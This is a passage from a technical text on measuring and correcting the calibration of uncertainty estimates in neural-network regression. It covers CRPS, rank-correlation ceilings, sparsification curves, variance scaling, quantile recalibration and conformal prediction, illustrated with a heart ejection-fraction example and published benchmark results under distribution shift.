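For a fixed set of σ values, testing the average of L is therefore equivalent to testing the average of z². The score can compare two networks on the same patients, but it doesn't separate the quality of the estimates from the quality of the σ values.

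The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, punishes confident errors less severely than the likelihood does. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as a comparison between the true outcome and the predicted cumulative distribution F, where F(t) is the predicted probability of a value no greater than t:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

The term 1[t ≥ y] is 0 below the true value and 1 from there upwards. The score is in the same units as the target, and as σ approaches zero it approaches the absolute error. For an estimate of 45%, the two scores compare as follows:

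| True value (%) | σ | Negative log-likelihood | CRPS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.1 | 798 | 3.94 |
| 41 | 3 | 1.99 | 2.56 |
| 41 | 8 | 2.20 | 2.65 |
| 33 | 3 | 9.10 | 10.31 |
| 33 | 8 | 3.20 | 7.96 |

If a network predicts almost no variance for a patient and its mean is wrong, the likelihood worsens drastically but the CRPS only slightly. One such patient in a thousand could decide which network has the better likelihood, while the CRPS might barely change even if the error matters a great deal to a clinician. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* mentions that critics consider the likelihood insufficiently robust. Reporting both scores makes it easier to see whether a few extreme cases explain a difference between networks.

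### The ceiling on correlation

Ranking quality needs a different measure. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the patients once by σ and once by absolute error. If no values are tied and d is the difference between a patient's two positions, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Suppose a third version of the network assigns σ values of 4, 3, 8 and 6 to patients D, E, F and G, whose errors are still 1, 5, 7 and 11 points. Each patient's σ rank differs from their error rank by one, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Doubling every σ would leave the correlation at 0.6 because the ranks would not change.

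A correlation of 1 looks like the natural target, and *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes it as perfect agreement. But, as the first section noted, even a network that knows every patient's true σ falls well short of it. Its error for each patient is σ × ε, where ε is a random draw from a standard Gaussian. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

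ln|error| = ln σ + ln|ε|

The second term has a variance of π²/8, or about 1.23, whatever the patients are like. If ln σ is normally distributed across patients with standard deviation s, then ln|error| has a variance of s² + 1.23. Its covariance with ln σ is s², so the correlation between the logarithms is

s / √(s² + 1.23)

Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of logarithms, so its value differs slightly, but it has a similar upper limit. The table shows what a perfect network can achieve if the median σ is 5 points.

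| Spread s | Range holding about two-thirds of σ values (points) | Correlation of the logarithms | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all exactly 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 to 8.2 | 0.41 | 28% |
| 1 | 1.8 to 13.6 | 0.67 | 61% |
| 2.3 | 0.5 to 50 | 0.90 | 89% |

A correlation of 0.9 would require a range of σ values that is hardly possible for ejection fraction. If each error is drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the ordinary linear correlation between σ and absolute error can't exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80, however much σ varies between patients.

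The last column applies the same reasoning to the relative log-likelihood, which Schäfer and colleagues use because the plain likelihood depends mostly on accuracy. The score is 0% for a constant σ equal to the RMSE, and 100% if each patient's σ equals her actual absolute error. Schäfer and colleagues call 100% perfect uncertainty quantification, but reaching it would require knowing the size of each random error in advance.

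Correlations from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly. A correlation of 0.41 may be perfect on one set of patients, while 0.5 may be mediocre on another. The ejection-fraction network of Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues had a correlation of 0.29 between σ and absolute error. By the formula above, a perfect network would also score 0.29 if s were 0.34. With a median σ of 5 points, two-thirds of the σ values would then lie between 3.6 and 7.0. So the 0.29 could mean that the network estimates σ poorly, or that the patients' ejection fractions are about equally hard to predict.

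A hospital can estimate the ceiling for its own network, since it knows all the σ values. For each patient, it multiplies σ by a random ε to create an artificial error that matches σ by construction. It then calculates the correlation and repeats the process thousands of times. The average is the correlation the network would have if its σ values were right. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) shows that the weak point of this method is the assumed shape of the errors, because the reference values for both correlation and ENCE depend strongly on it. Pernot recommends repeating the simulation with a heavier-tailed distribution, and not using the measure as a pass-or-fail test if the two references differ by more than chance would explain.

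### Removing the most uncertain patients first

A sparsification curve, also called a confidence curve, plots the average prediction error for the remaining patients as those with the most uncertain predictions are removed one after another. Unlike a correlation, it shows how much a hospital would gain by sending those patients to a clinician.

For the third version of the network, the average error of all four patients is 6 points. Removing F, who has the largest σ, lowers it to 5.67, and removing G lowers it to 3. Removing D then raises it to 5, because this leaves only E, the patient the network was most confident about, whose error is 5 points. The right-hand end of such a curve is erratic because only a few patients remain.

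Researchers usually compare the curve with an oracle, which removes patients in order of their true errors, largest first. For these four patients, the oracle's averages are 6, 4.33, 3 and 1. The area under the sparsification error, or AUSE, is the average gap between the two curves after both are divided by the overall average error. Here the gaps are 0, 1.33, 0 and 4 points, which average 1.33, so the AUSE is 1.33/6, or 0.22. An AUSE of zero would mean the patients were removed in perfect order of error. The AUSE also depends on how error is measured. In tests on sharpening low-resolution images, *CUPID* (2026) generally reports a lower AUSE with squared errors than with absolute ones.

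The oracle curve is unreachable for the same reason that a correlation of 1 is. Pernot therefore replaces it with a reference curve computed from artificial errors, drawn from the stated σ values as above. Comparing the actual curve with this reference also shows whether σ is too large or too small overall, provided the curves are not divided by the overall error. Pernot recommends plotting the RMSE, because the average reference curve then hardly depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution. In one materials dataset, the actual curve lay below the reference, which indicated that σ was too large. The variance of z was 0.5, which also indicated that σ was too large, by a factor of about 1.4.

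### Two comparisons of the measures

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested four measures on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They created four datasets, each with 100,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The noise was constant in the first and varied with the input in the second. In the third, each outcome came from one of two curves, as with patient K. The fourth had a gap in the training data, as with patient C.

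On each dataset they trained a deep ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model, which assigns a score to every possible value and can therefore represent several peaks. They also scored the true distribution that generated the data. The table shows some of their results. Lower values are better for every measure except Spearman's correlation.

| Data | Predictor | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | AUSE | Spearman |
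|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | True distribution | 0.0003 | −0.90 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Varying noise | True distribution | 0.0001 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Two curves | Deep ensemble | 0.0229 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Two curves | Energy-based model | 0.0018 | −0.65 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Gap in training data | Deep ensemble | 0.0145 | 36.4 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gap in training data | Energy-based model | 0.0298 | 31.2 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

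With constant noise, no order of removal is better than any other, so even the true distribution has an AUSE of 0.59. That supports Pernot's objection to the oracle.

The two-curve data show that a ranking measure can give a bad model a good score. The ensemble predicted the average of the curves with a wide distribution, much like an estimate of 50% for patient K. Its estimates were wrong nearly everywhere, but σ matched the size of the error almost exactly, so the AUSE was close to perfect. Calibration error and likelihood both revealed the failure. On the data with a gap, those two measures differed on which model was worse.

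Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also varied the number of test cases from 8 to 65,536. All four measures had settled by about 1,000 cases. Calibration error settled with the fewest, followed by AUSE and then likelihood. The researchers conclude that calibration error is the most stable and the easiest to interpret. They advise against Spearman's correlation, which was far from zero on small test sets and approached zero as the sets grew.

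The near-zero correlations are very unlikely to be right. An AUSE of 0.01 means that removing cases by σ followed the order of the errors almost perfectly, so the rank correlation should have been near 1, not the reported −0.04. For the varying noise, σ was proportional to |cos(1.5πx)|. If the inputs x were spread evenly, the variance of ln σ is π²/12, and the ceiling formula gives 0.63 for the true distribution instead of 0.03. The software may have correlated the indices returned by a sorting routine instead of the ranks, which is a common programming mistake. Whatever the cause, the results don't justify abandoning rank correlation. The findings on the other three measures don't depend on these correlations.

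Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 datasets because they considered four measures on four artificial datasets too narrow a basis. They calculated all the measures from the same estimates and σ values, but the measures often produced different rankings of the datasets by calibration. Some even gave contradictory results for the same correction of σ, so a developer could choose whichever measure made a method look successful. They judged ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion, rather than calibration error, the most dependable.

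Two measures can disagree because they detect different faults, so agreement between them is questionable evidence of quality. There is still good reason to prefer ENCE to a calibration curve, because it detects random σ values that the curve misses, although ENCE depends on the number of groups. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* reports a conflict between measures, in which variance outputs did well on ENCE but poorly on correlation measures for unfamiliar molecules.

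### Patients whom the average hides

Every calibration measure so far can look good even when the model is badly calibrated for one kind of patient. Suppose a tenth of the test patients are children, whose errors are typically twice the stated σ, while adults' errors are typically 0.82 times σ. The average z² is then 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4, or about 1. The 90% intervals contain 96% of adults' true values but only 59% of children's, yet overall coverage is 92%, close to the target. If children make up a tenth of the patients at every level of σ, ENCE is also near zero, because the average squared error matches the average predicted variance in each group of patients with similar σ.

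Pernot distinguishes consistency, which is calibration at each level of σ, from adaptivity, which is calibration for each kind of input. One of his artificial datasets had noise that grew with the input, and he gave every case the same σ. The variance of z was 1.00, and the dataset was consistent because there was only one level of σ to check. But it was not adaptive, because σ was too large for some inputs and too small for others.

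To detect this, the hospital has to record information that the confidence values don't contain, such as age, scanner or image quality, and calculate coverage or the average z² separately for each group. These estimates are imprecise for small groups. With 20 children and a true coverage of 90%, the observed coverage would have a standard error of 6.7 points, so 80% could easily be chance, but 59% almost certainly could not. Dividing the children further by scanner would leave too few in each group to draw any conclusion.

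The measures suit different questions that a hospital might have:

| Question | Measure | Result for a perfect network | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the intervals contain the stated share of true values? | Coverage at several levels | The stated share | Random or constant σ; the size of the misses |
| Is σ the right size on average? | Average z² | 1 | Errors in σ that cancel out; unreliable with heavy tails |
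| Is σ the right size for both confident and unconfident predictions? | ENCE | About √(B/(πM)) with Gaussian errors | Constant σ |
| Which of two networks predicts better distributions for the same patients? | Negative log-likelihood and CRPS | Depends on the noise | Whether the estimates or the σ values are better |
| Do larger errors tend to come with larger σ? | Rank correlation | Well below 1; simulate it from the σ values | The scale of σ |
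| How much does the average error fall if the most uncertain patients go to a clinician? | Sparsification curve | The simulated curve, not the oracle | Estimates that are bad in a predictable way |
| Is σ right for children, or for one scanner? | Coverage or average z² within that group | The stated share, or 1 | Groups that nobody recorded; faults in very small groups |

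## Correcting the confidence values on held-out data

If the standardised errors on held-out patients are too large on average, a hospital can increase the σ values without retraining the network. The hospital needs labelled patients who were not in the training data, because training has already shrunk the network's errors on the patients it was trained on.

### One factor for all patients

Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by the same number s, and choose the s that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out patients. For m patients with standardised errors z, and leaving out terms that don't depend on s, the loss is

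m ln s + Σ z² / (2s²)

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, show that the minimum lies where s² equals the average z². Variance scaling therefore multiplies every predicted variance by the average squared standardised error. Five invented held-out patients show the arithmetic:

| Patient | Size of error (points) | σ | z² | Corrected σ |
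|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| S | 10 | 5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| T | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The average z² is 2.25, so every variance is multiplied by 2.25 and every σ by 1.5. This makes the average z² of these five patients exactly 1, however good or bad the network is, so the hospital has to check the result on other patients. Five patients are also far too few to set the factor reliably. If S's error had been 5 points instead of 10, every σ would have been multiplied by 1.28 instead of 1.5.

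Laves and colleagues tested variance scaling on four medical tasks: estimating the density of tumour cells in breast tissue, a person's age from scans of the hand, the position of a surgical instrument in video, and the position and angle of a needle in three-dimensional scans. They trained three types of network for each task, all with a variance output and Monte Carlo dropout. The twelve fitted factors ranged from 1.26 to 3.98, all above 1, so every network was overconfident before scaling.

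One of the age networks had 90% intervals that contained only about 50% of the true values. If its errors were normally distributed, the intervals would need to be wider by a factor of 1.645/0.674, or 2.44. The fitted factor was 2.54. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values on every task, but some intervals at lower confidence levels became too wide. A single factor cannot correct the intervals at every confidence level if the errors aren't normally distributed.

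### Relabelling the quantiles

In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) correct each level of the predicted distribution separately. For every held-out patient, they calculate the predicted probability of a value at or below the recorded one. They then replace each level p with the share of patients for whom this probability is at most p.

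Suppose only 80 of 100 held-out values fall below their predicted 95% quantiles. The correction relabels the predicted 95% quantile as the 80% quantile. If 95 of the 100 fall below their predicted 99.5% quantiles, the predicted 99.5% quantile becomes the new 95% quantile. For patient A, with an estimate of 45% and a σ of 3, the 95% quantile moves from 49.9% to 52.7%.

Kuleshov and colleagues fit the correction with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Here the observed shares can't decrease as p rises, so the curve passes through them. A hospital with few patients can divide its data into parts and, for each part, train a network on the other parts and fit a correction to the part left out. It then averages the corrected predictions.

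Quantile recalibration lowered the calibration error of an approximately Bayesian neural network on all eight tabular datasets tested. On data about car fuel consumption, for example, the error fell from 0.102 to 0.021. The recalibrated network also had a lower calibration error than a deep ensemble on every dataset, but the ensemble was not recalibrated.

Quantile recalibration can give intervals the right coverage even when σ is random. Levi and colleagues applied it to artificial cases with random σ values, using 6,000 held-out cases, and the calibration curve became almost perfect.

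When the σ values were informative, the two corrections performed about equally well. Levi and colleagues applied them to a network that locates objects in road scenes and measured the ENCE for each of four outputs. The ENCE was initially between 12.6% and 25.4%. Scaling σ by a single factor lowered it to between 4.7% and 8.4%, and quantile recalibration lowered it to between 3.9% and 12.6%. Each method did better on two of the outputs.

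### From predicted to observed error

Isotonic regression can also correct σ directly, as Levi and colleagues mention. The hospital sorts the held-out patients by σ and fits a non-decreasing curve to their squared errors. In order of σ, the squared errors of patients P to T are 9, 36, 0, 100 and 36. Wherever a value is smaller than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value decreases. The result is 9, 18, 18, 68 and 68. The corrected σ values are the square roots of these, which are 3, 4.2, 4.2, 8.2 and 8.2.

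This method can correct small and large σ values differently, but it gives Q and R the same σ, and does the same for S and T. It also never returns a σ outside the range it found on the held-out patients. A new patient with an original σ of 12 would receive 8.2, the same as T, even though the larger value might have signalled an unfamiliar heart. Levi and colleagues preferred a single factor partly because it imposes no such limits and is less prone to overfitting.

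Bin-wise variance scaling instead divides the held-out patients into groups and fits a separate factor to each. The original version groups them by σ. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) also groups cases by a property of the input, to make σ right for each kind of case. It compares the variants with isotonic regression on predicted molecular energies.

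### Corrections that cannot improve deferral

Variance scaling leaves the order of the σ values unchanged, so a hospital that defers its most uncertain quarter of patients would still send the same ones to a clinician after the correction. Isotonic regression from σ to error never reverses the order of two patients, but it creates ties, so the hospital needs another way to choose between tied patients.

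Quantile recalibration also preserves the order when every prediction is a single Gaussian. Each quantile lies a certain number of σ from the estimate, and the correction changes that number in the same way for every patient. With mixtures, the order can change. Patient K, with peaks at 40% and 60%, has a 90% interval about 25 points wide, slightly narrower than patient B's 26. If the network were so underconfident that its 50% intervals contained 90% of the true values, the corrected 90% intervals would be 20 points wide for K and 11 for B.

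As Laves and colleagues rejected more of the most uncertain hand scans, the average squared error of the rest fell steadily with their dropout network but rose at first with a deep ensemble. They attribute the difference to the ensemble's poorer calibration, overlooking that their correction multiplied every uncertainty value by the same factor and so could not change the order of the scans. The dropout network must already have ranked the scans better than the ensemble did.

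Separate factors for different groups can improve the ranking. In the previous section's example, errors were typically twice the stated σ for children and 0.82 times σ for adults. Multiplying by these factors would change a σ of 5 to 10 for a child and 4.1 for an adult, so the child would go to the clinician first. All these corrections matter if the hospital defers every patient whose σ is above a fixed threshold, a rule discussed in a later section.

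### Conformal prediction

Variance scaling relies on the bell curve to turn σ into a 90% interval. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using the held-out errors themselves:

1. Choose a score that is larger when the prediction is worse, such as the absolute error |y − μ|.
2. Calculate the score for each of n held-out patients and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
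4. For a new patient, include every value of y whose score would be no larger than that.

With 99 held-out patients, k is 0.9 × 100, so the interval uses the 90th smallest score. The formula adds one because the new patient also has a score, although the hospital can't see it yet. If she resembles the others, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out score if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 90%.

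With eight or fewer held-out patients, k is larger than n and a 90% interval has to be infinitely wide. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out patients, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

Using the absolute error as the score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Suppose half of the patients are like A, with a true σ of 3, and half are like B, with a true σ of 8. The 90th smallest score is typically about 10.3 points. Both A and B then have an interval from about 35% to 55%. The probability that it contains the recorded value is 99.9% for A and 80% for B.

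Dividing each error by the network's σ lets the interval width vary by patient. If the 90th smallest value of |y − μ|/σ is 1.9, A's interval is 45 ± 5.7 and B's is 45 ± 15.2. Like variance scaling, this method multiplies every σ by one number, but the number is chosen to give 90% coverage instead of an average z² of 1. A single error of 60 points could greatly increase the variance-scaling factor but would hardly change the 90th smallest value.

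Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from a network that outputs quantiles, usually the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. The score is the distance from the recorded value to the nearer end of the predicted interval, counted as negative if the value lies inside. If the predicted interval runs from 38% to 50%, a recorded value of 53% has a score of 3 and one of 47% has a score of −3. If the 90th smallest score is 2, the method moves both ends of every interval outwards by 2 points, so this one becomes 36% to 52%. If that score is negative, the intervals shrink. Every interval's width changes by the same number of points, which again leaves the order of the widths unchanged.

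### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the held-out patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the interval contains the new patient's recorded value with probability exactly k/(n + 1) if no scores are tied, and at least k/(n + 1) if some are. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly and its σ values are random, although the intervals may then be too wide to be useful. It doesn't hold for patients from a different population, such as those at a hospital with different scanners, a case covered in the next section.

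The probability is an average over new patients. Dheur and Ben Taieb note that learning the exact distribution for each input from finite data is impossible without strong assumptions, and that calibration averaged over inputs is more attainable. In the example with children, the original intervals contained 59% of children's recorded values and 92% of all recorded values. A conformal correction based on |y − μ|/σ would narrow all the intervals to bring overall coverage down to 90%. Coverage would then be about 94% for adults and only 56% for children, which would satisfy the guarantee even though the children needed wider intervals.

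The hospital can instead run the procedure separately for children and adults, which guarantees average coverage within each group. Nine held-out children are enough for a 90% interval, but that interval would depend entirely on the largest of their nine scores.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* that the probability also averages over the possible sets of held-out patients. A hospital uses only one such set, and if it contains unusually easy cases, the intervals will be too narrow for every later patient. With 99 held-out patients and no ties, the long-run coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 90%. A hospital could therefore easily end up with 87% coverage, even with a formal guarantee.

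### The comparison on 57 datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb's 2023 study of 57 tabular datasets also compared methods of correction. They used mixture networks trained on either the negative log-likelihood or the CRPS, and networks that output 64 quantiles. They compared correcting these networks on held-out data with adding a penalty for poor calibration to the training loss. The held-out data was 15% of each dataset, or about 30 cases in the smallest and several thousand in the largest.

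Corrections fitted on held-out data gave significantly better calibration than penalties for all three kinds of network. The 2023 study attributes this to the conformal guarantee. It proves that quantile recalibration is a form of conformal prediction if the observed count is divided by n + 1 instead of n, where n is the number of held-out cases. The score is the predicted probability of a value below the recorded one.

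For mixtures trained on the likelihood, the penalties improved calibration without significantly worsening the CRPS or the likelihood, whereas held-out corrections generally worsened the CRPS. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose each penalty's strength so that the CRPS rose by at most 10% on validation data. For the quantile networks, conformalised quantile regression beat the penalties on both calibration and CRPS. Combining a penalty with a held-out correction didn't significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen the other scores.

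The likelihood after quantile recalibration depends heavily on how the correction interpolates between held-out cases. A correction that jumps from one case to the next leaves some values with no probability density, so the negative log-likelihood becomes infinite. Joining the points with straight lines still made the likelihood much worse, while a smooth curve had a smaller effect. A hospital that only needs a 90% interval can ignore this problem.

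Dheur and Ben Taieb also tried fitting the correction to the training cases, which left 80% of the data for training instead of 65%. Calibration was worse than with held-out cases, but still tended to be better than with the penalties.

Their 2024 paper builds the correction into training. At each step, the method recalibrates the predictions on the current batch of up to 512 cases and minimises the negative log-likelihood of the corrected predictions. It still needs a final correction on held-out data, because the network has already seen the training batches. The method kept the calibration and, on most of the same 57 datasets, gave a better likelihood than correcting an ordinary network after training. Each training step took nearly twice as long.

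### Correcting an ensemble

A deep ensemble can be corrected by adjusting each member separately or by adjusting the combined prediction. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) compared the two approaches in image classification using temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme with a single fitted number. The table shows their results for networks trained on 50,000 images in 100 classes. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted confidence and the share of correct answers.

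| Prediction | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 9.8 |
| Ensemble of uncorrected networks | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each corrected | 2.1 |
| Ensemble of corrected networks | 13.2 |
| Ensemble corrected after averaging | 3.4 |

All three ensembles had the same accuracy, 78.4%. Averaging makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident but worsens it if they are already well calibrated.

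The formulas for an ensemble's variance show that the same problem arises in regression, which Rahaman and Thiery did not test. Suppose that, averaged over many patients, the ensemble's squared error is 36 and its spread is 6.8. The members' average squared error is then 42.8. If each member has been corrected separately, the average of their variances is also 42.8. Combining the members adds the spread again, which gives a total variance of 49.6 for a squared error of 36, so the ensemble's σ is about 17% too large. Fitting one correction factor to the combined prediction avoids this.

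Schäfer and colleagues apply such a factor to the individual members by multiplying each estimate's distance from the ensemble's mean by it. With a factor of 1.5, patient L's five estimates of 52, 55, 50, 57 and 51 become 51.5, 56, 48.5, 59 and 50, and the mean stays at 53. A hospital that calculates another quantity from each member's estimate can then see how the corrected spread affects that quantity. For shallow ensembles trained using a likelihood based on their own spread, the fitted factors were close to 1.

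Corrections also affect comparisons between methods. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles narrows once their members are properly calibrated. Laves and colleagues report that their corrected dropout networks were better calibrated than an ensemble, but they didn't correct the ensemble. Comparing corrected methods with uncorrected ones mostly measures the effect of the correction, which was very large for the mean-variance networks that Jordahn and colleagues tested.

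### How many held-out patients each method needs

The table shows how much each correction typically varies by chance. The figures for variance scaling and isotonic regression are for normally distributed errors, and they would be larger if the errors had heavier tails. The figures for the other two corrections don't depend on how the errors are distributed.

| Correction | Typical chance variation | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
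|---|---|---|---|
| Variance scaling | In the factor for σ | 7% | 2% |
| Quantile recalibration | In the share below the 95% quantile | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Isotonic regression with ten distinct levels | In σ at each level | 22% | 7% |
| Conformal prediction at 90% | In long-run coverage | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |

A hospital with 100 or 200 labelled patients can therefore fit one factor or one conformal quantile reasonably well, but it should be wary of anything more flexible. Laves and colleagues also tried correcting with a small neural network of 16 hidden units. On the breast-tissue task, with 600 held-out images, one regression network's calibration error was 0.11% before correction, 0.15% after variance scaling and 0.36% after the flexible correction. On the other three tasks, with 850 to 2,248 held-out images, the flexible correction did about as well as a single factor and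 sometimes better.

Rahaman and Thiery fitted their single temperature with 50 to 500 images and found that corrections with more parameters overfitted sets of that size, but *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) reports no significant overfitting with a more flexible correction trained to predict quantiles. Fitting a whole variance head on held-out data, as described earlier, worked with 200 molecules in one favourable case.

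These numbers refer to independent cases. Laves and colleagues' 2,248 held-out frames of surgical video came from at most six operations, and neighbouring frames tend to have similar errors. Similarly, ten ultrasound videos from each of 20 patients provide much less information than one video from each of 200.

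## Calibration on familiar data and after the data change

Every correction in the previous section assumes that later patients resemble the held-out ones. This assumption can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, starts to examine children or installs a network that another hospital trained. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) measured how much it damages the prediction intervals of several common methods. Their benchmark is a good starting point because it applies the same held-out correction to every method before the shift.

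### Twelve datasets and five methods

The benchmark has 12 datasets of small images, 64 by 64 pixels, with 6,592 to 20,614 training images each. The target is always a single number. Six datasets use synthetic images, which made it easy to control the shift, and six use real ones. Gustafsson and colleagues compared five methods, all built on ResNet-34, a standard image network:

- a single-output network with conformal intervals of one fixed width
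- a plain ensemble of five single-output networks
- a mean-variance network
- a deep ensemble of five mean-variance networks
- a network that outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles

They trained 20 networks of each kind and averaged the results over five randomly chosen networks or ensembles. They then moved both ends of every interval by the same distance, so that exactly 90% of the values in a validation set fell inside. The validation images always came from the same source as the training images, so if far fewer than 90% of the test values fall inside their intervals, the change in the data is the cause.

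The table gives the coverage of the corrected 90% intervals on the test images, in per cent.

| Target | Training and validation images | Test images | Fixed width | Plain ensemble | Mean-variance network | Deep ensemble | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells (synthetic) | 1 to 200 cells | The same | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Number of cells (synthetic) | 51 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
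| Number of cells (synthetic) | Under 50 or over 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | 0° to 90° | The same | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | 15° to 75° | 0° to 90° | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | Under 30° or over 60° | 0° to 90° | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
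| Volume of the left ventricle | Contracted hearts | Filled hearts | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Area of a brain tumour | Randomly chosen scans | Other scans from the same collection | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Area of a skin lesion | Three Austrian collections | An Australian collection | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, prepared and stained differently | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
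| Area of buildings, from the air | Austin and Chicago | Rural Austria | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

Without a shift, every method's coverage was within about a percentage point of 90%. On the first shifted set of cell images, even the deep ensemble covered only 59% of the true values. Coverage was 60% to 80% on heart volumes and, for three of the five methods, 55% to 70% on tissue images. No method reached 90% on any of the six real datasets. The results were similar when Gustafsson and colleagues repeated most of the tests with 80% and 95% intervals.

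The heart images come from a public collection of 10,030 ultrasound videos, each with recorded volumes for the contracted and filled ventricle. Gustafsson and colleagues trained and corrected the networks on contracted hearts, then tested them on filled ones; the volumes in their two example images are 40 and 86 millilitres. No hospital would use a network this way, so the heart result is best treated as a stress test. The changes in the skin and tissue datasets are closer to what happens when a network moves to another hospital.

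Coverage fell less when the shift was smaller. Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in the test images step by step, and coverage fell at each step. On most datasets, coverage also fell more where the networks' average error had grown more. The tissue images were the clearest exception.

### Coverage beyond the training range

Coverage for a whole test set hides how badly the intervals fail on unfamiliar data. In the second chair dataset, the training angles run from 15° to 75°. If the test angles are evenly spread from 0° to 90°, two-thirds of them lie inside the training range. With 90% coverage inside that range, the familiar chairs alone would contribute 60 percentage points to the overall coverage. The fixed-width intervals covered 61.6% of all the chairs, so under these assumptions they would have covered only about 5% of those outside the range.

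By the same calculation, coverage was higher in gaps within the training range than beyond it. The deep ensemble's intervals covered about 39% of the chair angles in the gap between 30° and 60°. For cells, they covered about 27% of the counts beyond the training range and 51% of those in the gap. A network trained on ejection fractions from 40% to 70% may therefore give very misleading intervals for a patient at 20%, while a gap in the middle of its training data could be less harmful.

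Overall coverage also depends on how many unfamiliar cases the test set contains. If only one chair in twenty had been outside the training range, the fixed-width intervals would still have covered about 86% of all chairs.

### Why the intervals don't widen enough

Training adjusts the variance output only for inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose the example network computes its variance from two internal features, s for image sharpness and h for an unusually small heart:

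ln σ² = a × s + b × h + c

If h is close to 0 for every adult in the training data, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is also close to 0, so b stays near its random starting value. Suppose h is 5 for patient C, the six-year-old, and the other terms give a σ of 3. If b is 0.3, her variance is multiplied by e^1.5 and her σ becomes 6.4. If b is −0.3, her σ becomes 1.4. Networks with these two values of b output nearly the same σ for every adult, so no test on adults would distinguish them.

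The tissue images may be an example of the second case. On validation images, the deep ensemble's intervals were wider on average than the plain ensemble's (1,109 pixels against 853). Yet on the test images they covered 55% of the true values and the plain ensemble's covered 81%. The most likely explanation is that the variance outputs shrank on tissue with unfamiliar staining. Gustafsson and colleagues leave the cause open, and note only that the methods whose interval width varies with the input did badly there. (The plain ensemble's width varies too, but it comes from disagreement between members.)

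A deep ensemble gives some protection against such accidents because it averages the members' variances, and the largest ones dominate. If half the members have a b of 0.3 and half have −0.3, C's average variance is 21.2, which gives a σ of 4.6 even before the spread is added. But the estimates can still be wrong in the same direction, as in the earlier example of networks trained on adults that all overestimate for children. If σ stays the same and every estimate acquires the same extra error, the coverage of a 90% Gaussian interval falls quickly:

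| Shared error | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Equal to σ | 74% |
| Twice σ | 36% |
| 10 points, with a σ of 3 | 5% |

The mean-variance network achieved roughly 73% on heart volumes. A shared error of one σ would be enough to produce that figure, as would errors about 50% larger than before with no common direction.

A correction fitted to held-out old data can't account for either change. The fixed-width intervals for heart volumes were about 47 millilitres wide, which was enough to contain the true volume for 90% of contracted hearts but only 60% of filled hearts. This result doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee, which requires exchangeable data. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that the guarantee can create a false sense of security when users overlook this condition. A hospital could restore average coverage by fitting a new correction to labelled patients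 from the new population, but it would first have to notice the change.

### Rejecting images with unusual features

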